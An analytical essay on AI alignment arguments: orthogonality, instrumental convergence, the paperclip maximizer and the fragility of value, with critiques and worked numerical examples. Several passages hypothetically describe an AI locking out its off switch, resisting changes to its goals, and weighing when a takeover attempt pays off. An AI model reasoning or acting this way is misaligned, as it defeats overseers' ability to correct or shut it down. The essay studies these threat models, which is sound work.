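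Reasoning from evidence depends on the mind in the same way. If you draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. Yudkowsky says another mind could follow Bayes' theorem just as faithfully and get 2/7. For example, it might have started out certain that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that drawn balls are not put back, which would leave two red and five white. In Yudkowsky's view, a mind stripped of every starting assumption would be no more able to reason than a rock, so it could not serve as a neutral judge.

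Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A mind is a physical system, and everything it concludes or does follows from its construction and its experience.
2. For any mind that accepts an argument, someone could in principle build a similar one that rejects it.
3. So no argument moves every possible mind, and that includes arguments for treating people well.
4. A machine will therefore have humane values only if something in its construction or experience gives it those values.

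This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that builders can leave morality to the machine, but it doesn't show that a machine is likely to turn out badly. That conclusion also requires the premise that the methods people actually use to build AI will usually fail to produce the values they want. Yudkowsky defends that premise in other essays.

### What is possible and what is likely

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* contains what looks like an argument about likelihood. A trillion bits or fewer can specify about two to the power of a trillion minds, a number with some 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky says that any claim about all these minds therefore has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

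A generalization can be true of a very large number of cases, though. For example, every mind in that collection takes at most a trillion bits to specify. A philosopher who thinks that every rational mind would accept some moral argument will say that accepting it is also a property that doesn't vary, and the number of possible minds gives her no reason to reconsider. The little grey man is a better argument because it shows how to build a mind that would reject the moral argument.

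The count also doesn't show which minds people will build, since engineers don't pick programs at random. In a LessWrong thread opened in 2012 to discuss the essay again, the reader stcredzero asked about the much smaller set of AIs that a near-term human civilization could practically invent. Another reader similarly argued that the share of mind design space occupied by machines that torture simulated people has almost nothing to do with the odds of getting one, because such a machine would come from somebody's deliberate choice or from a small error in an attempt to build a friendly AI.

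I think the most serious weakness in using the essays to forecast anything is that a map of all possible minds doesn't show which kind training will produce. Today's language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them further on human judgements. That could make them much closer to human minds than a random program would be, at least in some respects. It could also make them sound human while having quite different goals. The argument is still about selection, as in the April 2026 LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which links to *No Universally Compelling Arguments*.

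### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example from mind design space is the paperclip maximizer. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines it as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how long each one lasts. With enough knowledge and computing power, such an agent could find a way to turn the world into a paperclip factory. It would resist people who tried to stop it, because its utility function gives no weight to people.

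It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention seems to be a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. He described a kind of hostile AI with no human qualities "except for pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it in passing and didn't present it as a new idea. Bostrom (2003) used the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July and put online about a week later. He cites two works by Yudkowsky but credits nobody for the paperclips.

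Yudkowsky's message came out more than four months before the paper, but Bostrom probably wrote the paper well before the conference, and the two men knew each other's work. Yudkowsky believes he described the idea in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but apparently nobody has. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* page once traced the idea to conversations between the two men around 2003, but was later edited to credit Yudkowsky alone. By June 2004 people on SL4 were discussing the maximizer as a familiar example. The blog essays began more than two years after that, so they can only have passed on an existing idea.

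The example shows that a machine could be extremely good at achieving a goal that people find worthless. Each step in turning the planet into paperclips helps a machine whose only goal is paperclips, so the usual objection that this would be stupid applies only to someone who wanted something else. The maximizer might even make itself more intelligent, as LessWrong's older wiki article explains, because that would lead to more paperclips. It isn't cruel. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that an AI might pursue its goals so differently from people that comparing it even to a human psychopath wouldn't help.

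Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip story to be about an AI that people give one goal, but whose internal workings settle on another that looks random to us. The most efficient way to satisfy that second goal happens to be making tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. LessWrong now prefers the name "squiggle maximizer" for this. The March 2003 message doesn't mention any such process, so his account of what he meant rests on his memory. People often retell the story as one about a factory owner who asks for paperclips and a machine that takes the order too literally.

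Bostrom's paper supports part of the popular version. He first uses paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, then returns to them to show what could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing a goal system. It is therefore fair to read the maximizer as a warning about badly designed goals, though the idea of an AI servant that follows instructions too literally was added later. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky offered a forecast. The example shows that a mind can combine such a goal with great ability, but it does not show how often that will happen.

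The computer scientist Venkat Arun accepts that a machine indifferent to human life would be a catastrophe for humanity, but doubts that it would leave a dead world. Making paperclips on a vast scale might produce exploration, conflict, cooperation and perhaps culture as side effects. Whether such a future would be worth anything depends on whether Yudkowsky is right in his separate claim that human values are fragile.

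### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two named claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where either can vary without the other. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

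Bostrom's version closes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. The little grey man example shows that for any argument, some possible mind rejects it, but that mind might be unintelligent. To know whether a superintelligence could reject morality, you need a claim about highly intelligent minds. Bostrom supplies one by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so being better at it doesn't favour one goal over another.

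The idea has a clear precedent in David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom welcomes the support but says the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong. Beliefs might sometimes motivate by themselves, but strong enough desires could override them. An agent could also be very intelligent without ever forming the beliefs in question, or be so alien that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

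In a footnote he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that builders could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked, including a humane one. Elsewhere in the paper he claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand. It is less obvious if they train a system on human behaviour, since making that system care only about sand might be quite hard too.

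Bostrom had already said in a 2003 paper, before the essays, that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, so the basic claim did not originate with them. The essays supplied the fullest early case against the idea that a ghost in the machine would correct its values. Bostrom's later account begins by describing human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, as Yudkowsky's map shows them, though the passage he quotes comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter. Bostrom supplied the name "orthogonality thesis", the definition of intelligence and the exceptions.

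### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. So even if orthogonality is true, we might be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goals.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It will make a million next year if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off at the start of the year, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected output is therefore 900,000. Fitting a lock that stops anyone from switching it off would mean making 1,000 fewer paperclips, but would raise the expected output to 999,000. An expected utility maximizer would fit the lock, even though it values its survival only as a means to making paperclips. A machine whose goal was to make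 postage stamps would do the same, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the machine makes.

Steve Omohundro had made this kind of argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. His opening example was a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off because it can't win games while off. He argued that AI systems would also tend to acquire resources, use them efficiently, improve themselves and protect their utility functions from change. He called these tendencies "drives" and accepted that designers could counteract them. In the paperclip example, for instance, a designer could give the machine as much utility for being switched off as for carrying on, but it would then have no reason to avoid being switched off by accident.

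Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says that the underlying idea is the same, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filling in a tax return helps people with many of their goals, he notes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But it might change them to win the trust of trading partners, because others want it to, because it wants to become a different kind of agent, or because storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is worth.

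Yudkowsky wrote of "convergent instrumental values" four years before Bostrom used nearly the same name. In the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, a reader called Roko suggested that if the structure of the universe contains objective values, many possible minds would come close to them. He thought Omohundro's drives captured the best aspects of human civilization. Yudkowsky answered that convergent instrumental values are not objective and can't serve as values for everyone. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants cheesecakes would each try to stay alive and take every resource for itself, so each would be better off with the other dead.

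Another reader had already linked to Omohundro's paper on that thread, so the blog's readers were also getting the argument from him. Omohundro is the more likely origin of instrumental convergence. Bostrom, who contributed to the blog, could have picked up the phrase there or in conversation, or he could have combined the two ordinary words himself.

### Would a clever machine discover morality?

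Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and do it. Yudkowsky once had a similar hope, and in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he lists his 1996 self among the people who wanted to create an AI free of human constraints so that it could arrive at virtue on its own.

A moral realist replied in the comments that programmers could give an AI a lot of knowledge about what humans think is right and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where the code would come from. The realist answered that some code would be running, but that if people already understood it, the AI wouldn't be smarter than they are. That is partly right, since Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have named its best move either. But they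 had specified what counted as winning, and the realist has to say what plays that part in ethics.

Many philosophers would also say that the essay attacks a claim they never made. They call an argument "universal" if any rational mind ought to accept it, and they already know that such an argument won't persuade every possible system. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) confirms that Yudkowsky's conclusion isn't special to ethics, since for any proof in arithmetic, some possible mind rejects it. If arithmetic can be objective despite this, morality can be too.

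But an AI has a reason to get arithmetic right whatever its goal is, because a machine that adds badly will make fewer paperclips. It has no similar reason to act morally unless doing so serves its goal. Bostrom granted in 2003 that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but this leaves open whether it would care about morality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Even if full rationality requires being moral, planning ability alone could make a machine dangerous. To defeat this reply, a realist would have to show that nobody can become very good at planning without also coming to care about what is right, and I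 don't know of a convincing argument for that.

### Recent criticism of convergence

Recent philosophers have paid more attention to instrumental convergence. *The Selfish Machine* (2024) sets out an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AIs will have no humanlike drive for dominance, because natural selection didn't produce them. On this view, people who fear power-hungry machines are anthropomorphizing them. The standard reply, which depends on the instrumental convergence thesis being true, is that a machine with no urge to dominate anyone may still need resources to achieve its goals.

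In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds some tendency for the agent to keep its desires, leave less to chance and choose options that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and gathering resources, and concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Defenders of the thesis can reply that keeping options open often means staying switched on and holding resources, but this depends on the agent's situation. Random desires are also no better a guide to trained systems than random minds are.

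In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the specific claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. They argue that an agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. But a paperclip maximizer that really does calculate expected utility would judge a change of goals by the goals it has beforehand, and would normally reject the change because it leads to fewer paperclips. Whether other kinds of AI protect their goals depends on how they make decisions, and rationality alone may not settle the question.

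## Complexity and fragility of value

On 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a machine with nearly right goals could still produce a worthless future, for example if its builders gave it most of human morality but missed one thing. This case is more useful to consider than a paperclip maximizer, which hardly anyone would set out to build. Readers often merge the 2009 claim with his earlier one that human values are complicated, but the two need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

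### Many desires, no short rule

The earlier claim comes from *Thou Art Godshatter*, a November 2007 essay whose title borrows a word from one of Vinge's novels. It builds on the point that evolution turned what began as means to reproduction into ends in themselves. Nobody before the twentieth century had a concept of genetic fitness, and people use contraception without feeling that they have defeated the purpose of their lives. They want sweet food, sex, friendship, children and many other things, and no formula connects these wants.

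Complexity of value is the claim that nobody can compress what people value into a short rule. The evolutionary account of human values makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A hedonist can accept that account and still say that the things people value matter only because they feel good, which is a short rule. To answer her, Yudkowsky needs the further point that many people want more than the feeling. For instance, they want their friends to really be their friends.

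A reader commenting on the 2009 essay raised a cleverer objection. Deep Blue judged chess positions with a function of some 8,000 parts. If somebody deleted them all, its programmers could write equally good ones, because they know that the aim is to win. The reader suggested that human values might also be implementation details serving some simpler aim, which a successor could recreate as needed. Another reader replied that a Deep Blue that enjoyed those 8,000 parts, whether or not it won, would regard their loss as a disaster, whatever its programmers had been trying to do. The reply is right about humans, who have no reason to adopt evolution's "aim" as their own.

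*Value is Fragile* then goes further: "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile." Complexity is how long a description of human values has to be, and fragility is how much people lose if that description is slightly wrong. If a thousand unrelated goods each contributed a thousandth of a life's worth, the full list would be long, but leaving out one item would lose only 0.1% of that worth. If a life's worth were instead its comfort multiplied by its freedom, the rule would be very short, but a life with no freedom would be worth nothing, however comfortable it was.

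### Three futures with one thing missing

In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky supports the claim that value is fragile mainly with three thought experiments. Each describes a mind that has nearly all of human value but lacks one part.

The first mind lacks boredom. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. The second mind knows which feelings people enjoy most but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but does none of these things. Yudkowsky calls it its own "experience machine", a phrase the philosopher Robert Nozick used in 1974 for a device that gives its user any experience he likes. The third mind values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but neither it nor anything else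 is conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible mistake would be fatal, not that every mistake would be, and he offers the three minds as evidence. They are persuasive up to a point, since most people would be dismayed to learn that the rest of history was one pleasant afternoon repeated endlessly. But each example removes a whole component of value and leaves the others perfect. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, examined the argument in 2019 and noted that these are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong. A mind that gets bored a little less easily than people do is also slightly wrong, and the examples don't show whether that mistake would be fatal.

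Yudkowsky also answers the objection that this view is parochial. He imagines a critic who would be happy with a galaxy of agents who are nothing like humans and who find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with that too, and he thinks a future that goes right looks like that, with strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't have it, would not produce variety by accident.

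### The premises

Put in order, with the steps that the essay leaves unsaid, the argument goes like this:

1. People value many different things for their own sake, and a mind can be extremely capable without valuing them.
2. Some of those things are indispensable, so a future that lacks even one of them has almost no worth.
3. Unless somebody passes on human values in reliable detail, the goals that shape the future will leave out something indispensable.
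4. Whatever has those goals will optimize intensely, and nothing they leave out will survive by luck.
5. A single goal system will control the outcome, so no other agent will have the resources to supply what is missing.
6. Nobody will correct the goals later.
7. The future will therefore contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky argues for the first three premises, there or in earlier posts. He mostly takes the next three for granted, though the thought experiments depend on them. A mind can fill the reachable universe with one experience only if it optimizes without limit and has no rivals. He also rules out later correction, writing that once human values are gone "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". That follows only if everyone who still has those values has lost the power to act on them. Readers of Overcoming Bias had just spent December reading his case that an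 AI might become vastly superhuman very quickly, which would have made all three assumptions seem more natural.

The thesis of the 2009 essay covers anything that might steer the future, including people as well as AI. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the dispute over Grace's post, stressed that Yudkowsky never claims in the essay that anyone will write down a formula for human values and hand it to a machine. Turner treats fragility as a kind of sensitivity, meaning how much the worth of the outcome changes when the motives of whoever is in charge change by a certain amount. This depends on the kind of change and on how the rest of the world reacts. Two people who agree completely about human values can still disagree about fragility if one imagines a single all-powerful maximizer and the other imagines many limited systems that people keep adjusting.

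### An example with ten units

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose an optimizer divides a person's 10 units of resources between two goods, a and b, but its objective includes only a. It gives all 10 units to a. How much value the person loses depends on how the two goods combine.

| True value | Best split | Value of best split | Value when a gets everything | Share that survives |
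|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| √a + √b | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% |
| a + b | any | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The optimizer makes the same mistake in every row. Value is fragile in the first row because neither good is worth anything without the other. In the second, each good has diminishing returns but is worth having by itself. In the third, the goods are perfect substitutes.

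Adding more goods makes the difference larger. With 100 goods whose total value is the sum of their square roots, an optimizer that knows about only 99 still achieves 99.5% of the best possible value. Under this rule, more complicated values are *less* fragile because each component matters less. If the goods are multiplied instead, omitting one still eliminates all the value.

The unstated premises matter in the first row too. If the optimizer is mild and stops once a has 7 units, b keeps 3 and the value is 21, which is 84% of the maximum. If a second optimizer that maximizes only b controls half the resources, the two produce 5 units of each good and reach the maximum of 25, although neither has human values. This works only because the second optimizer happens to maximize the good that the first neglects. If it maximized thumbtacks instead, b would stay at zero. And if a person who cares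 about both goods can watch and intervene, she will stop the transfer as soon as a passes 5.

"Slightly wrong" is also ambiguous, because a goal can have the wrong weights or the wrong form, and the wrong form can do far more damage. Suppose the optimizer correctly multiplies the goods but weights them a little unequally, maximizing a^0.6 × b^0.4. It chooses 6 and 4, for a true value of 24, so people lose 4%. Now suppose it maximizes 0.51a + 0.49b. Those weights are closer to equal, but the formula treats the goods as substitutes, so the optimizer puts everything into a and the true value is zero.

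Small numerical errors can also be disastrous in some environments, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for an agent that confuses instrumental with terminal value. The agent can reach an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 1,000 and the whole cycle takes 10,000 steps, pursuing the real goal yields an average reward of 0.1 per step. If a faulty reward function gives the intermediate state a twentieth of M, the agent can collect 50 at every step by staying there, and it never goes on to the goal. The proof uses an environment built to show the effect, so it doesn't establish how common such environments are. But unlike the 2009 thought experiments, it gives a case where every goal is present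 and one small number is wrong.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

The closest thing to a mathematical version of the fragility argument is in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021). *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes fewer than L of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot pursues its fixed objective forever.

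Their first result is that if the world settles into a stable state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something its objective does mention, so it would not yet have finished optimizing. The minimum may be quite comfortable, so this need not be a catastrophe.

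The main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to or below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Without this condition, the guarantee fails. In many cases, diminishing returns to each attribute, or increasing difficulty in getting more of it, is enough to meet the condition.

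Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, and the designers choose to optimize only revenue and the quality of engagement. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

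This qualifies the table above, where a plain sum lost nothing because giving up one unit of b always yielded one unit of a. With squares in the constraint, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If none can go below zero, an optimizer whose objective includes only two of them pushes both to about 7.07 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. So fragility depends on how goods compete for resources as well as on how they combine in value. The loss is only 29% because no attribute can fall below zero. The arbitrarily bad outcomes in the theorem require that something people care about can get arbitrarily bad.

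The theorem does not need the second premise in its strong form, since no attribute has to be indispensable. It still assumes the fourth, fifth and sixth, because a single robot optimizes a fixed objective to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relax those assumptions. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains on its objective are real gains. If the person can replace the objective at regular intervals, a malicious enough robot could still wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before she reacts, so her only safe move is to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources, she can keep telling it to work on whatever currently matters most and get steady improvement, at least until the attributes matter about equally. For this to work, the robot must not change the world faster than she can respond, and it must not stop her from changing the objective.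 A superhuman machine that resists changes to its goals would violate both conditions.

Their paper opens with the story of King Midas. Its discussion of earlier research covers the economics of incomplete contracts and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once people optimize for it, but doesn't mention the 2009 essay. The mathematics is therefore better evidence that Yudkowsky anticipated the result than that he was its source. He may still have influenced it indirectly, since Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, co-wrote one of the works on Goodhart's law that the paper discusses.

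### Is anything really indispensable?

Hanson, one of the first to comment in 2009, wrote that he had read all the posts and still disagreed with their grand conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or thought good values were unlikely only from now on. Yudkowsky answered that people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so of course the path looks fortunate. This explains why the past looks lucky, but it doesn't address the more troubling half of the question, whether other processes that produce minds might also produce something worth having.

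When other readers pressed him on that, Yudkowsky gave rough odds. He gave an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of something like human boredom, and a low chance of a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximizer produced by careless programming, he rated the same chances medium, low and low. These odds weaken the third premise for aliens. If boredom has a medium chance of evolving elsewhere, a future that inherits nothing from humans might still avoid the endless loop.

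LessWrong readers were still debating this years later. One said he valued an octopus's life less than a human's but more than a paperclip. If so, a civilization of intelligent octopuses would contain more than "almost nothing of worth", even though its values were not inherited from humans. Another reader disagreed, saying that a future without humans has no value for humans, however good it is for the octopuses. Most people would probably agree with the first reader, and if they do, Yudkowsky's thesis is too strong as worded. A weaker version is still defensible, in which an artificial mind's goals may be far more arbitrary than those of an animal that evolved to feel pleasure and pain. How much weaker it is depends on whether training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.

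In the 2009 comments, Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early design for digital money, instead sorted evolved values by whether they would survive without special effort. He thought that if one AI came to dominate the future, only the first of his categories would be likely to last, but that many others could survive naturally if none did. Another commenter replied that he had missed the point, because the survival of many values is no comfort if losing a single critical one is fatal, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether any such critical values exist.

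Grace's doubts in 2019 were partly about learning: she suggested that machines might learn values as well as they had learned human faces. Faces also seem complex and fragile, since nobody can write down a rule for what a face looks like, and a picture with no nose fails as a face. Yet by 2019 machine-learning systems were producing faces that people mistook for photographs. The comparison is evidence against the idea that a machine can't learn a complicated concept from examples. It is less reassuring about intense optimization, because drawing a typical face is easier than searching every possible image for the one that a face detector scores highest, and the top-scoring image is often unrecognizable.

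John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought it was misleading to talk of "any distance" from true values, because nobody knows how to measure that distance. Two goals that seem close to a person may be far apart in the way a machine represents the world. Human values may be robust to the errors people find natural but fragile to those machines make. The ten-unit example shows the difficulty on a small scale, since the proxy with the more accurate weights caused all the damage.

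### One controller and no second chance

A 2009 commenter accepted that relentless optimization of an imprecise goal would probably make the universe dull, but said this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else; otherwise, there would be competition. Grace similarly argued that if AI becomes a large part of the world's systems without abruptly taking over, people can keep modifying it and building new versions. The outcome then depends on how strongly badly aimed systems push away from good futures compared with how strongly people can push back, and on whether the corrections go deep enough before AI makes most of the decisions.

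She is right that the argument needs this premise, and the theorem about omitted attributes supports her. Whether the premise is true depends on how fast AI improves and whether it resists correction. A slow transition makes it easier to notice and fix mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will, particularly if the flawed systems are profitable.

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether having many powerful agents would help if none of them shared your values. He could see why people feel that it would, but he couldn't find a strong argument for it. Several maximizers might divide the universe between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better than paperclips alone. One reader suggested that agents who have to live with each other are under pressure to cooperate, and that a variety of viewpoints makes everyone less likely to overlook the same thing. Another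 gave the example of a selfish person today. The rest of humanity doesn't share his values and could easily take everything he owns, but laws and moral norms usually leave him enough to live as he likes. This shows that fragile values can coexist when the strong respect the weak, but it gives no reason to expect that respect from machines unless people manage to build it into them or into the institutions they work under.

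### Carlsmith's distinctions

Carlsmith also distinguishes several claims that people had given the same name. He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly after full reflection, a future that one optimizes intensely will be worth little to the other. A separate claim is that small psychological differences lead people to different values after reflection. If both were true, most people would have reason to dread each other's ideal futures. Carlsmith doubts the second because he expects slightly different versions of one person often to reach the same conclusions in the end. He also wouldn't be surprised if the futures other people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his standards.

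He also gives cases where value is not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be delighted with a universe full of them, although a paperclip maximizer would be very unhappy with only one. Someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips. Most importantly, an agent that places even a modest value on others getting what they want can leave them quite well off, as long as it understands what they want and satisfying them doesn't take too many resources. If an AI came to care about people that much, they could do well even if its other goals were fairly strange.

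A general argument, which Carlsmith draws from the literature on Goodhart's law, supports the fourth premise. A slightly wrong goal agrees with the right one in familiar situations, but extreme optimization searches far outside them, where the two goals diverge. The result should therefore be worth about as much to you as a universe picked at random. This is a reason for suspicion, but it assumes that the agreement disappears completely at the extremes, and in two rows of the ten-unit table it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks that neither this argument nor Yudkowsky's examples are enough to tell us when value is fragile. For example, he finds it unclear how hard an AI with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty would have to optimize before it behaved very differently from a really helpful and honest one.

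His most useful point is about whether an AI would try to take over. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and a world run by humans at v. If it has no scruples about the means, it should try whenever its chance of success is greater than v. If takeover is so easy that the chance is 99.9%, it will try even if the human-run world would give it 99% of everything it wants. Fragility makes no difference to that decision. Even a superintelligence with excellent values might take over, with good results, unless those values included an objection to ruling. Yudkowsky's original claim is therefore about how good the world would be after an all-powerful AI took control, not whether the AI would take control.

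Fragility matters to an AI's decision about whether to rebel when takeover is difficult. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants from a human-run world has no reason to rebel unless it is almost sure to win. If our ideal future would give it only 1% of what it wants, a 2% chance of success is enough. In this version the problem is that the *AI* dislikes what humans would do with the future. Carlsmith concludes that people could reduce the danger by credibly promising AIs a share of what they want, which would make a human-run future worth more to them. He acknowledges that it is strange to imagine AIs reasoning in such philosophical terms, and an AI with mostly short-term goals might not care what humans do with the galaxies.

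### Knowing human values and caring about them

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had undermined part of the older case for pessimism. As he read them, MIRI's writers had expected it to be very hard to specify human values, that is, to obtain a function that programmers can use and that scores outcomes roughly as people would. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person in most everyday cases. Barnett thought that if this part of the problem had proved much easier than expected, and well before superintelligence, people who had relied on its difficulty should become more optimistic. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that alignment as a whole was solved.

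Yudkowsky and others connected with MIRI replied that they had never doubted a superintelligence would understand what people want, since a machine that intends to outwit people needs to understand them very well. They thought the hard part was getting it to care. Barnett wasn't persuaded that this had always been their view. He thought the simplest explanation of what MIRI had published before 2018 was that people there had expected human values to be hard for machines to learn. He also objected to treating complexity as part of fragility after the fact, since MIRI had listed them as separate theses.

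The reply is correct about the 2009 essay. *Value is Fragile* says that human values won't appear from nowhere to overrule a paperclip maximizer's utility function. That claim is about the machine's goals, and it doesn't require the machine to be ignorant of human values. In the ten-unit example, an optimizer could predict perfectly that people value a × b and still put everything into a.

Barnett's point has more force against the third premise, that human values will be lost unless somebody passes them on in reliable detail. In 2009 nobody knew how to write that detail down. Developers could now use a model that has absorbed much of it from human writing as the standard for training another system, so one part of the task has become easier. It remains uncertain how well such a standard holds up against a powerful optimizer. The over-optimization that Gao and his colleagues measured is a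 reason for caution, because a standard that is reliable on ordinary cases can still reward the wrong thing in the extreme cases that an optimizer finds.

### Fragile futures under human control

Yudkowsky's thesis seems to imply that the danger is over if humans keep control and pass on their values. A commenter doubted this in 2009, writing that humans varied a lot and that a future built on some average of everyone's morality might still horrify him. MacAskill (2025) develops this worry much further in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. William MacAskill is a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He argues that a future without extinction or an AI takeover could still miss most of the value it could have had.

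His opening calculation supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of extinction would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making any surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much, though the ratio depends on both assumed figures. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the second essay in the series, begins the case for putting the value of a surviving future that low.

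Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war and very little animal suffering. The essay lists many ways this seemingly near-perfect society could still go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing. They might own vast numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them as software. They might fill the world with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge when those matter too, or insist on friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. They might stay in one solar system when most of the possible value lies in settling others, or settle the others when they should have left them alone. Any choice they make will be a catastrophe according to some serious moral view.

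MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one flaw can do so much damage by treating the value of the future as a product of factors, as in the first row of the ten-unit table. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. The model illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that the factors multiply, which is what makes value fragile. The factors may also not be independent, because a society that is wise about digital minds will probably be wiser than average about other things.

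MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument examines particular views about value and doesn't rely on multiplication. On a view such as total utilitarianism, value grows in proportion to the resources that go into it. Since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Some views avoid this by putting an upper limit on how good things can get. But if they count good and bad separately, and treat the common-sense utopia as mostly great, then one bad part in 10^22 can be enough to spoil a civilization that covers all the stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse find only a narrow group of views on which great futures are easy to reach, and they consider those views implausible for other reasons. Someone who is sure that the common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible may distrust the theories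 for this reason.

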